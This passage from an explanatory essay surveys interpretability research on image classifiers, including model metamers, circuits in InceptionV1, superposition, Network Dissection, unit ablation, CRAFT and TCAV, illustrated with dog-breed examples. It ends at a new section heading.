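A classifier may therefore recognise a Welsh springer partly by some fine pattern that no breeder has noticed. The pattern might be a real property of the coat, so using it isn't necessarily a mistake. But the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so the pattern might instead come from the way people photograph these dogs. In either case, the network could pick out the right dogs, and so have the right extension, without relying on what people understand by the breed.

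### Noise that a network can't tell from a photograph

An adversarial example looks the same to a person as the original image, but the network classifies it differently. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) examines the opposite case: pictures called model metamers, which are nearly the same to a network but may look completely different to a person.

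Any system that recognises things has to ignore some differences, such as which way a dog is facing. A unit that adds two pixel values gives 4 for both (3, 1) and (2, 2), and no later unit that depends only on this sum can distinguish the two pairs. Metamers show whether a network ignores the same differences as people do.

To make each image, the researchers recorded the activations that a photograph produced in a chosen layer of the network. They then started from random noise and changed its pixels until the image produced almost the same activations in that layer. All the later layers depend on that layer, so their activations matched too, and the network gave the image the same label as the photograph. People saw the computed image and chose one of 16 categories.

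Metamers made from early layers usually looked like the original photograph. Those made from late layers often looked like noise, and people's accuracy in recognising them fell almost to chance. This happened with all ten standard networks the researchers tested, and networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on repainted photographs, which makes a network rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers easier to recognise.

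Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers. So each network is insensitive to some differences that other networks detect, beyond what the task requires. People might have such quirks too, but nobody can compute a person's metamers, because that would require reading and matching the activity in their brain. Feather and colleagues think the quirks are avoidable, since some changes to training and design reduced them.

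The result makes it harder to say that activations in a late layer represent a dog, because many unrecognisable pictures produce the same activations. But training included no such pictures, so it didn't teach the network to reject them. A person can reject them at once without having practised on them.

### Training against small changes

Researchers can use adversarial training to make a network resist adversarial examples. For each training picture, the program finds the small change that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed picture correctly. Pictures computed to make such a network report a class are easier for people to recognise than those computed from an ordinary network.

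For example, suppose two breeds differ in how red the coat is, with averages of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and in a faint pattern, with averages of 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The pattern is the more reliable cue because its averages are further apart relative to its spread. The best simple classifier weights each cue by its average for the first breed divided by its variance (the standard deviation squared). The coat gets a weight of 1/1 = 1 and the pattern gets 0.1/0.0025 = 40, so a program that raises the score will mostly change the pattern.

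Ilyas and colleagues proved, for a model of this kind, that adversarial training works as if every cue varied more than it does. If we add 1 to both variances, the weight on the coat becomes 0.5 and the weight on the pattern about 0.1. The program will then mostly change the coat, which a person can see, but the network loses some of the benefit of a reliable cue.

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in every version they tried, while training with random changes of the same size didn't. Adding a smoothness constraint to an ordinary network's metamers helped somewhat, but less than adversarial training did. People still recognised the late-layer metamers less well than photographs. Resistance to small changes doesn't fully explain the results, because two networks that resisted them equally well differed considerably in how recognisable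 their metamers were.

These results suggest that a network can learn cues closer to the ones people use. But a clear picture of a dog computed from an adversarially trained network is evidence only about that network, not about ordinary classifiers.

### Whether the pictures help people predict anything

If a computed picture shows what a unit responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on units in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). People saw examples for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The examples were either computed pictures or real photographs that had activated the unit strongly or barely at all.

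*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a second, harder experiment. People saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. If a unit responds to a dog's head, for example, covering the head should reduce its activation more than covering the tail.

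| What people had to choose | No examples | Computed pictures | Real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The photograph that activates the unit | close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The covered copy that activates the unit more | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Guessing would get 50% in both experiments. The computed pictures did help, but ordinary photographs helped more in the first experiment and about as much in the second. This is disappointing because the method's main advantage was supposed to be that it separates the cause of an activation from things that merely accompany it. In the first experiment, people who already knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that individual units did not become easier for people to understand with larger networks, larger training sets, newer designs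 or different training methods.

### From the picture to a concept

Freiesleben makes three objections to reading concepts from computed pictures. The first is that the result depends on the starting picture, the settings and chance. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives an example from a network that predicts brain responses. The researchers computed pictures to activate the network's version of a brain area that responds to faces. Every run gave something like a face, but the details varied, and the picture with the highest activation wasn't the clearest one.

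His second objection is that people tend to see familiar things in ambiguous pictures. In an example from Olah and colleagues, one unit's computed picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When they made several pictures that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Someone who had seen only the first picture would have reported that the unit detected dogs' heads.

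Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone can also make the pictures misleading on purpose. They altered networks so that the computed pictures showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the networks' accuracy on photographs barely changed. Few people will ever encounter a network altered in this way, but the result proves that computed pictures can fail to reflect how a network behaves on photographs.

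They then checked an unaltered InceptionV1. For each label, they compared the activations from a computed picture with those from real photographs, layer by layer. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs with the same label, and 0 means no more similar than photographs with different labels. The similarity stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The network labelled the computed cats correctly, but in most layers their activations resembled those from photographs of cats only about as much as activations from photographs of pizzas did.

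Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which pictures give a unit its highest and lowest activations isn't enough to predict its other activations. For example, two units might both give 1 for a computed springer and 0 for a blank picture, yet give different activations for every photograph of a real dog. The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible network, but the 82% in Borowski's experiment shows that computed pictures do carry some information about the networks people train. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to come up with ideas about what a network has learned, then testing those ideas by other means.

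Freiesleben's remaining objection is that a picture doesn't show how a unit affects the network's answer. This matters less for pictures of whole breeds, because the unit pictured gives the breed's score, so we already know its role. For a unit in the middle of the network, a convincing picture of a dog's head doesn't show whether the network needs that unit to recognise dogs. To find out, researchers have to switch the unit off or trace the weights that lead from it.

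## The dog-head detectors of InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced weights by hand in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) to find circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. One circuit they found detects dogs' heads, and it is some of the best evidence that a classifier can represent part of a dog as more than a patch of fur.

### Heads facing left and heads facing right

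The circuit spans four layers. In three of them it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and the other for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other through negative weights. Both then feed into units that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

The inhibition increases the difference between the two directions. Suppose a photograph gives the left-facing unit an activation of 1 and the right-facing unit 0.6. If each unit has a weight of 1 to the next unit in its own pathway and −0.5 to the next unit in the other, the activations in the next layer are 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. With weights of −1 between the pathways, equal evidence for both directions would cancel out. This is why Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

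They read all this from the weights. The connection between two units is a small grid of weights, for example five by five, which the network applies at every position in the picture. Each weight in the grid is for one position relative to the later unit. If the weight is positive, the earlier feature raises the later unit's activation when it appears at that position, and if the weight is negative, it lowers the activation. So if you already know what the earlier unit detects, the grid tells you where that thing needs to be. (The published grids are slightly simplified. Some connections in InceptionV1 have two steps, and the researchers multiplied the weights of the two steps together, ignoring the replacement of negative values with zero in between.)

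Some units in the circuit respond to a head with a neck. A dog facing left has its head to the left of its neck, and the weights are arranged so that the head raises the unit's activation only on the correct side. The example below shows such a unit for a left-facing dog, with invented weights and only three positions.

| Earlier unit | Weight on the left | Weight in the middle | Weight on the right |
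| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-facing head | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Right-facing head | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neck | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each earlier unit has an activation of 1 wherever its feature appears. A dog facing left has a left-facing head on the left and a neck on the right, so the total is 2 + 1 = 3. If we swap the head and the neck, the total is −1 − 1 = −2, and the unit's activation is zero. The activation is also zero for a dog facing right, which has a right-facing head on the right and a neck on the left. If all the weights were 1, the total would be 2 in all three cases, and the unit would respond to heads and necks in any arrangement.

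Training could easily have produced a unit that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Such a unit would also respond to heads facing either way, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training instead produced separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads.

This circuit can be reconciled with the evidence that ordinary convolutional networks can recognise things from disconnected parts. It concerns how a head joins a neck, not how a whole dog fits together. Parts of heads also influence the later units by more direct routes that bypass the left-facing and right-facing pathways. And the picture the researchers computed for a unit that responds to heads in any pose has a geometry no real head could have. So the arrangement of the parts affects how strongly these units respond, but a jumble may still activate them to some extent.

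### Seven kinds of evidence

Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that a unit detects what it seems to detect. They worked out the list for curve detectors, units in an earlier layer that each respond to curves at one angle. They carried out only some of the tests on the dog-head detectors.

| Evidence | Curves | Dog heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures computed to activate the unit | Yes | Yes |
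| Photographs that activate it | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial pictures that vary one thing at a time | Yes | Partly, with a 3D model of a dog's head |
| Rotating a picture, so that one unit's response fades as its neighbour's grows | Yes | Not reported |
| Weights leading into the unit | Yes | Yes |
| Later units that use it | Yes | Partly, since the left-facing and right-facing units feed the combined ones |
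| A handwritten copy of the circuit | Yes | Not reported |

They mention the 3D model in a single sentence, which doesn't describe how the unit responded.

A unit that responds to photographs of dogs' heads might be detecting only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Olah raises this problem in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about the project, and answers that the unit's computed picture combines a snout, eyes and fur in an overall structure. But computed pictures can mislead, so the evidence from the weights is especially useful here.

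The best evidence for the explanation of how the curve detectors work is a handwritten copy of them. The researchers wrote a small program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, based on their understanding of the circuit. The result behaved much like the trained curve detectors. A dog-head detector would be much harder to write this way because it depends on many more features.

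*Zoom In* describes a plan to test its account of the dog-head circuit by editing the network's weights, and Olah's talk reports an edit of this kind. When the researchers removed the detector for a right-facing head with a neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The account predicts these errors, which show that the detector affects the network's answer. But the talk gives the result in one line, without numbers. A fuller test would compare errors on right-facing and left-facing animals, because removing any important unit might cause errors on both.

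### Cars stored in dog detectors

InceptionV1 also has a unit that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of staying in a single car unit. Olah and colleagues introduced the term superposition for this.

A network can store information about a car in units that mainly detect dogs and still recover it. For example, suppose a layer has three units, each of which mainly detects one kind of dog.

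| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spaniel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Husky | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A later unit can detect cars by adding the three activations and subtracting 1.5. This gives 1.5 for a car and −0.5 for a single dog, which becomes zero. Another unit can detect spaniels by subtracting units 2 and 3 from unit 1, which gives 1 for a spaniel and −1 for a car. The three units therefore carry four features. The method fails if a spaniel, a terrier and a husky appear together, because their combined activations are the same as a car's. So superposition works best for things that rarely appear together.

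Larger layers can save far more units, because a layer of n units has only n directions that don't interfere with each other, while the number of directions that interfere only slightly grows exponentially with n. Olah and colleagues think that networks use superposition to free units for more important tasks. This is plausible, but the weights show only that the car signal spreads across several units.

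Mixed units are a problem for the claim that one unit stands for one concept. When unit 1 in the example is active, the picture may show a spaniel or a car, and switching the unit off damages the detection of both. InceptionV1 also has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its computed pictures show these as separate things, not as something that cats and cars have in common. Mixed units also make circuits harder to read. If two connected units have five meanings each, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relationships. Olah estimated that the researchers understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well.

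Superposition is compatible with Olah and colleagues' claim that features correspond to directions. The car in the example still corresponds to a direction, since adding the three activations in equal amounts recovers it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) even counts directions as "units", along with any other single number that a network computes from its input. But a layer has a limited number of neurons and an unlimited number of directions, so finding a direction that matches a word is less impressive than finding a single neuron that does.

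### Matching units with words

How often do single units match the things people have words for? To find out, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, collected pictures in which almost every point had labels for the object, part, material or colour there. There were nearly 1,200 labels in all. For each unit in a network, the researchers highlighted the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% across the whole collection. They then compared the highlighted places with the places that had a given label:

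overlap = area both highlighted and labelled / area highlighted, labelled or both

Suppose a unit highlights 100 points, 100 points have the label "dog", and 50 points are in both groups. The overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its overlap with some label was above 0.04, and named it after the label with the highest overlap. If both groups have 100 points, 8 shared points are enough, since 8/192 is 0.042. This threshold is low but well above chance. If the label covered 0.5% of the collection and was unrelated to the unit, the overlap would be about 0.0025.

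The researchers asked people to check the names the method gave to units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names written by other people.

They also tested whether single units match labels more often than random mixtures of units do. They replaced the 256 units in this layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that later layers could undo the mixing and give exactly the same answers. The number of different labels with a detector fell by 80%. If mixtures were as likely as single units to match a label, the number would have stayed about the same.

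Training tends to align single units with things people can name, but a network can be accurate without much of this alignment. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common method that rescales activations during training, the network had far fewer detectors and was slightly more accurate.

The names can also be wrong. Because the method keeps only the best label, it would name a unit that responds to both dogs and cars after the dogs alone. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes another unit whose best label was "cat", though it seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

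### Switching units off

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units that respond mostly to one label matter more than other units. They measured this preference, called class selectivity, as follows:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the label it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all other labels. A unit that averages 3 for Welsh springers and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 2/4 = 0.5. A unit that responds only to Welsh springers has a selectivity of 1, and one that responds equally to all 118 dog breeds in ImageNet and to nothing else has a selectivity of about 0.79.

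Morcos and colleagues then switched off units and measured how much the network's error rose. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, highly selective units mattered no more than the rest. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, they tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading. But they measured selectivity for labels, not for features such as ears, so they left open whether the same is true of feature detectors.

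Their measure of importance was also an average over all the labels, which can hide large effects on a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off a unit that responded to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 labels, a 23-point fall for one label lowers the average by about 0.06 points.

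More than half the units in the same layer caused a fall of over 10 points for at least one label. Some of these falls might be due to chance, since the researchers picked the worst of 365 labels each time, so they repeated the test with random directions. These did less damage to the worst-affected label than single units did. Selectivity predicted damage to the worst-affected label fairly well, but it predicted overall damage poorly.

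In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off groups of units in a VGG-16 trained on the same scenes. For each kind of scene, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much switching off each one alone harmed the network's recognition of that scene. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the results for larger groups. The middle column shows how well the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes; guessing would get 50%.

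| Units switched off | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results for other scenes were similar. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced the network's accuracy on that scene to 53.0%. This is strong evidence that a network can depend on a small group of units for one label, but weaker evidence about what those units mean. The researchers chose them by how much accuracy fell without them, not by the words they matched. The network could also recognise ski resorts without a "ski resort" unit, by combining units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. A network might identify a Welsh springer in the same way, through units for coats and ears that it also uses for other breeds.

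Switching off a unit shows that the trained network has come to depend on it, but not that the network needed to learn such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. Their networks had to minimise

error − α × average selectivity

so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In a ResNet18 trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy about where it had started. Encouraging selectivity did harm, and with the strongest setting accuracy fell to about 25%.

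Reducing selectivity to a twentieth of its usual level in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. CIFAR-10 includes dogs, so the network must still have recognised most of them even though hardly any of its units favoured them.

The selectivity might have moved from single units to directions, which are combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked by searching for the most selective combinations. Their selectivity also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. So near the output, directions may still have carried information about the label that single units no longer did. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that the selectivity of single units may mislead anyone trying to understand how networks work.

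### Is one unit one concept?

Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn some human concepts, but thinks the evidence is against single units representing them. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's prediction.

He finds the numbers from *Network Dissection* unimpressive on the first condition. Even the best examples have an overlap of only about 0.30, and he objects that the researchers gave no reason for setting the threshold as low as 0.04. Only a small fraction of the units in a ResNet pass that threshold. About three quarters of the labels match no unit, while "airplane" matches 37.

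Bau and colleagues defended the threshold by arguing that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. This justifies using the threshold to compare networks, but not calling a particular unit a dog detector because its overlap is 0.05.

A better defence is that the overlap score can make a good detector look bad. The method highlights only a unit's strongest responses, which may cover a small part of an object. If dogs cover 5% of the collection and a unit highlights 0.5% of it, the overlap can't be more than 0.5/5 = 0.10, even if every highlighted point is on a dog. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues found a unit whose overlap with airplanes was 0.09. Yet a cut-off on the unit's activation could tell airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. The network was trained on scenes, without any label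 for airplanes.

On the second condition, Freiesleben points to the small effect of removing single units. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to a ResNet's recognition of airplanes. Studies that removed groups of units make this doubtful. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five most important units for a scene lowered accuracy on that scene by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. In Bau's 2020 study, which Freiesleben doesn't discuss, removing 20 lowered accuracy almost to chance. But neither study tested his prediction directly, which would require choosing the units by their match with "airplane" and then measuring how well the network recognised airplanes without them.

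Defenders can also say that several units do the same job, so the others can compensate when one is removed. Leavitt and Morcos accept that this can make an important property look unimportant in ablation tests. Another possible reply is that selective units matter mainly during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that these units are important in the first few passes through the training pictures, so a trained network might do well without units it needed earlier.

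Given these replies, it is reasonable to say that some units detect dogs' heads or airplanes and that the network uses them. The replies don't support the claim that each concept has its own unit, which is false if 37 units together detect airplanes or one unit detects both cats and cars. But a network could have a concept without giving it its own unit, just as McClelland and Rumelhart's small network stored a typical dog without a dog unit.

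### Finding circuits automatically

Tracing circuits by hand takes a long time, and researchers who expect to find a dog-head detector may stop looking once they have found one. Automatic methods reduce both problems.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, look for the connections that a single unit depends on. Their program scores each grid of weights leading to the unit by how active the connection is and how much a small change in it would affect the unit. It then removes the grids with low scores, and those that remain form the unit's circuit. For one unit in AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 grids were enough for its activations to closely follow the original ones. Another unit responded to both terriers and metal cylinders, and the program found a separate circuit for each, which may help researchers tell the unit's meanings apart.

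*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that starts from example pictures instead of a unit. The program finds the units in neighbouring layers that most affect each other when the network processes those pictures. Given 100 photographs of cars, it found the car detector in InceptionV1 and the three units for wheels, windows and car bodies that Olah and colleagues had found by hand. It also found other units that respond to cars.

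They then tested whether such circuits affect the network's answer. They made pictures that each combined two things, such as a sports car and a loafer, and retrained InceptionV1 to name the pair. When they blocked the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it still recognised the loafer but not the car, and gave roughly equal probabilities to all the pairs that included a loafer. This nearly meets Freiesleben's second condition, though for a group of units rather than a single one.

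When Rajaram and colleagues chose the units by the size of their weights, blocking them had almost no effect, much like blocking random units. A large weight makes no difference if the unit it comes from is inactive, so reading a circuit from the largest weights, as Olah and colleagues did for the car, can mislead. The automatic method found the same units as the hand-drawn car circuit, which supports that circuit, but other hand-drawn circuits need checking too.

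More recent work often follows concepts through groups of units or directions. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces visual concepts across several units and layers. It criticises an earlier method for describing the concepts in each layer as directions that didn't line up with the network's own structure, which made it hard to tell exactly where a concept emerged.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of directions, here 32 at a time, which can separate features that share units. Bozoukov found directions for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both led to a direction for animals' faces in the next layer, which led to directions for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs.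 This is much like the circuit Olah and colleagues described, in which two orientations feed a feature that covers both, but it covers animals in general before narrowing to dogs. Bozoukov gives selected examples and not a full count, so it isn't clear how much of InceptionV1 works this way.

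## Parts of the English springer found across many units

Olah and colleagues started from single units and worked out what they detect. Other researchers start from a label, collect the photographs that a network gives that label, and look for recurring patterns of activation. Each pattern is a direction, usually involving many units. The website *LENS Project* shows ten such patterns for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, all from one ResNet-50. Its page on the *English springer (217)* marks three of the ten as important.

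LENS calls these patterns "concepts", but whether a network has concepts is the point in dispute. "Parts" is a safer word, since many of the patterns seem to correspond to a piece of the picture, such as an ear.

### From crops to parts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, introduced the method that LENS uses. For the English springer, it works like this:

1. Collect the photographs that the network labels "English springer", including those it gets wrong. The aim is to explain the network, not the people who labelled the photographs.
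2. Cut random crops from them, enlarge each crop to full size and run it through the network.
3. Record the activations in a layer near the output. With n crops and p units, this gives a table A with n rows and p columns.
4. Find two smaller tables, U and V, with no negative entries, so that A ≈ UV. Each row of V is a part, written as a list of p activations. Each row of U gives the amount of each part in one crop.

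The program chooses U and V to minimise the squared differences between A and UV. No entry in U or V can be negative, so parts can be added together but not subtracted. This makes the program more likely to find pieces of a dog than whole dogs that need correcting.

Suppose there are only three units and three crops.

| Crop | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Amount of part 1 | Amount of part 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
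| Ear | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole face | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Part 1 is (2, 1, 0) and part 2 is (0, 1, 2). Adding them gives the activations for the whole face. Unit 2 is active for both parts, so its activation alone doesn't show whether the crop contains an ear or a nose.

If people can't tell what a part is, the program can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeat the process in an earlier layer. This often splits the part into pieces that are easier to recognise.

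### How much each part counts

Suppose the class weight vector for the English springer is (1, 1, 0). The whole face then scores 4, of which the ear contributes 3 and the nose 1. LENS measures importance as a share of the score, averaged over the photographs, so the ear's importance would be 75% and the nose's 25%.

Fel and colleagues used a different measure in CRAFT, the total Sobol index. The program repeatedly multiplies the amount of each part by a random number between 0 and 1 and records how the class score varies. For part i,

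S_i = average variance of the score when only part i varies / variance when all parts vary

In the example, the score is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers. Each random number has a variance of 1/12, so the ear contributes 9/12 to the score's variance and the nose contributes 1/12. Dividing each by the total of 10/12 gives indices of 0.9 and 0.1. In earlier layers, where the score isn't a simple sum, the index also includes effects that a part has only in combination with others.

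According to *LENS Method*, the website marks a part as important if it is the most important one for at least ten images. In the example, the nose supplies a quarter of the score, but it would never be marked if the ear always contributed more. So the springer's seven unmarked parts may still affect the network's output.

### Eyes, nose and fluffy ears

The parts in LENS are numbered, and visitors have to interpret them from crops and computed pictures. In their own analysis of a similar network, Fel and colleagues described the English springer's parts as eyes, nose and fluffy ears. These are all on the head, and Welsh springers and Brittanys have them too. To tell these breeds apart, the network must either use other parts or respond to differences that the names leave out, such as the size of the ears.

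LENS also found ten close matches between the springer's parts and parts of other labels. It compares two parts by the angle between their directions. LENS analyses each label separately, so these matches suggest that the network reuses some features across labels. But a shared part can't distinguish two breeds unless one breed has more of it or their class weight vectors give it different weights.

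Some parts are shortcuts. The parts for "espresso", for example, include the handle of the cup. When a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", CRAFT traced the label to two parts, one resembling dirt and the other ski trousers. The ski trousers may be a part of "shovel" because many of the people in photographs of shovels are clearing snow.

### Testing the parts on people

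A program that looks for recurring patterns will find some in almost anything. Fel and colleagues therefore ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. The parts it found for "chain saw" were mostly based on colour and looked nothing like those from the trained network, so the recognisable parts must depend on the trained weights.

They also asked people to find the odd one out among five crops, all from photographs of the same class. Four crops showed one part and the fifth showed another. Machine-learning experts chose correctly 70% of the time and other people 61%, while guessing would be right 20% of the time.

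A harder test measured whether the parts helped people predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, people saw five photographs, each with the classifier's answer and an explanation of it, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without explanations. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions.

| | Husky or wolf | Kinds of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
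| No explanations | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| CRAFT | 94% | 86% | 52% |

The husky and wolf pictures came from the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which the classifier relied on snow to tell the animals apart. CRAFT was very good at revealing this, but neither it nor any other method tested helped with the foxes. Of the three tasks, telling two kinds of fox apart is the closest to telling two breeds of springer apart, so a list of parts may not explain how a network separates similar breeds.

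### Starting from a concept that people choose

CRAFT finds the parts before people name them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Been Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, in which people name the concept first. If you suspect that a network uses lawns to recognise springers, you collect pictures of lawns and some random pictures, then record the activations that both sets produce in one layer. You then fit a boundary that separates the two sets of activations as well as possible. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the lawn activations.

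For each photograph that the network labels as a springer, you then calculate

S = g · v

where g lists how quickly the springer's score rises as each activation in the layer increases. If S is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "lawn" raises the score. In the last layer, g is simply the class weight vector. As *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) explains, researchers can average S over the photographs and use a statistical test to compare the result with what random pictures give.

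This makes TCAV a natural way to look for shortcuts. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of checking whether a network that recognises doctors relies on whether the person is a woman. The network doesn't need to have been trained on the concept, but someone has to think of the concept before they can test for it.

The first half of the method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) reports that Kim's probes detected colours and shapes accurately in early layers, and more complex properties better in later ones. Results from such probes are among the main evidence that networks represent many properties as directions in activation space.

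### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

A probe can find information in a network even if the network doesn't use it. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a St Bernard on grass. The grass may account for much of the network's activations without helping it to recognise the dog.

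TCAV addresses this by measuring the effect on the score, but the best direction for reading a property may be the wrong one to test. For example, suppose unit 1 responds to the amount of spaniel ear plus the amount of grass, and unit 2 responds to the amount of grass alone. To read the amount of ear, you subtract unit 2 from unit 1, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). Now suppose the springer's score rises with unit 2 and depends on nothing else. Moving the activations along (1, −1) lowers the score, so a TCAV test would wrongly suggest that spaniel ears count against the springer. More ear raises only unit 1, so the direction to test is (1, 0), which leaves the score unchanged.

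Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call these the decoding and encoding directions. If z is the probe's output and x is the list of activations, researchers can estimate the encoding direction as

s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

In other words, they measure how much each unit tends to change when the probe's output changes. If ears and grass vary independently, each with a variance of 1, this gives (1, 0), which is correct. But if most photos of springers show them on lawns, so that ears and grass have a correlation of 0.5, it gives (1.5, 0.5). This correlation, which can also teach a network to use grass as a shortcut, would make the test wrongly indicate that ears raise the score when only grass does.

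Doumanoglou and colleagues moved activations along a property's encoding direction and counted the property as influential only if the effect on the network's answer differed significantly from the effect of moving along random directions. They first tested their method for finding the directions on artificial data, where they knew the true directions, and it recovered them.

Another control is to remove the information and see how the answer changes. Fel and Picard's team did this for CRAFT with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, repeated five times. They removed the parts one by one, starting with the most important, and the class score fell faster when they ranked the parts by Sobol index than by TCAV. This is good evidence that the network uses these parts, though it doesn't show that people have named them correctly.

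### What else the examples have in common

Räz argues that a set of examples can't determine the meaning of a concept, because the examples always share other things too. Where we see an aeroplane, a network may detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". This is a version of a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine raised about language. When someone points at something and says a word, the pointing doesn't settle which aspect of the thing the word refers to. Similarly, pictures of a springer's ears also show wavy hair next to a cheek.

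Fel and Boutin's team found that the texture of the peel was the most important part in about 90% of the photographs that a ResNet-50 labelled "lemon". The network also labelled an orange "lemon" because of its peel, so the part evidently covered some orange peel as well. Someone who had seen only the lemons might have said that the network had learned what lemon peel looks like.

Better comparisons can rule out some of the alternatives. In TCAV, for example, researchers can compare pictures of spaniel ears with pictures of the same wavy hair on a dog's chest, instead of with random pictures. The resulting direction then can't be about the hair alone. Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial pictures, in which researchers can change the shape of an ear without changing the hair. Each control excludes only the alternatives researchers have thought of, but this is also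 true of experiments on pigeons and infants.

Someone can also choose or alter the examples to mislead. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* describes attacks that make TCAV report false connections, such as one between corgis and honeycombs.

### Thousands of directions at once

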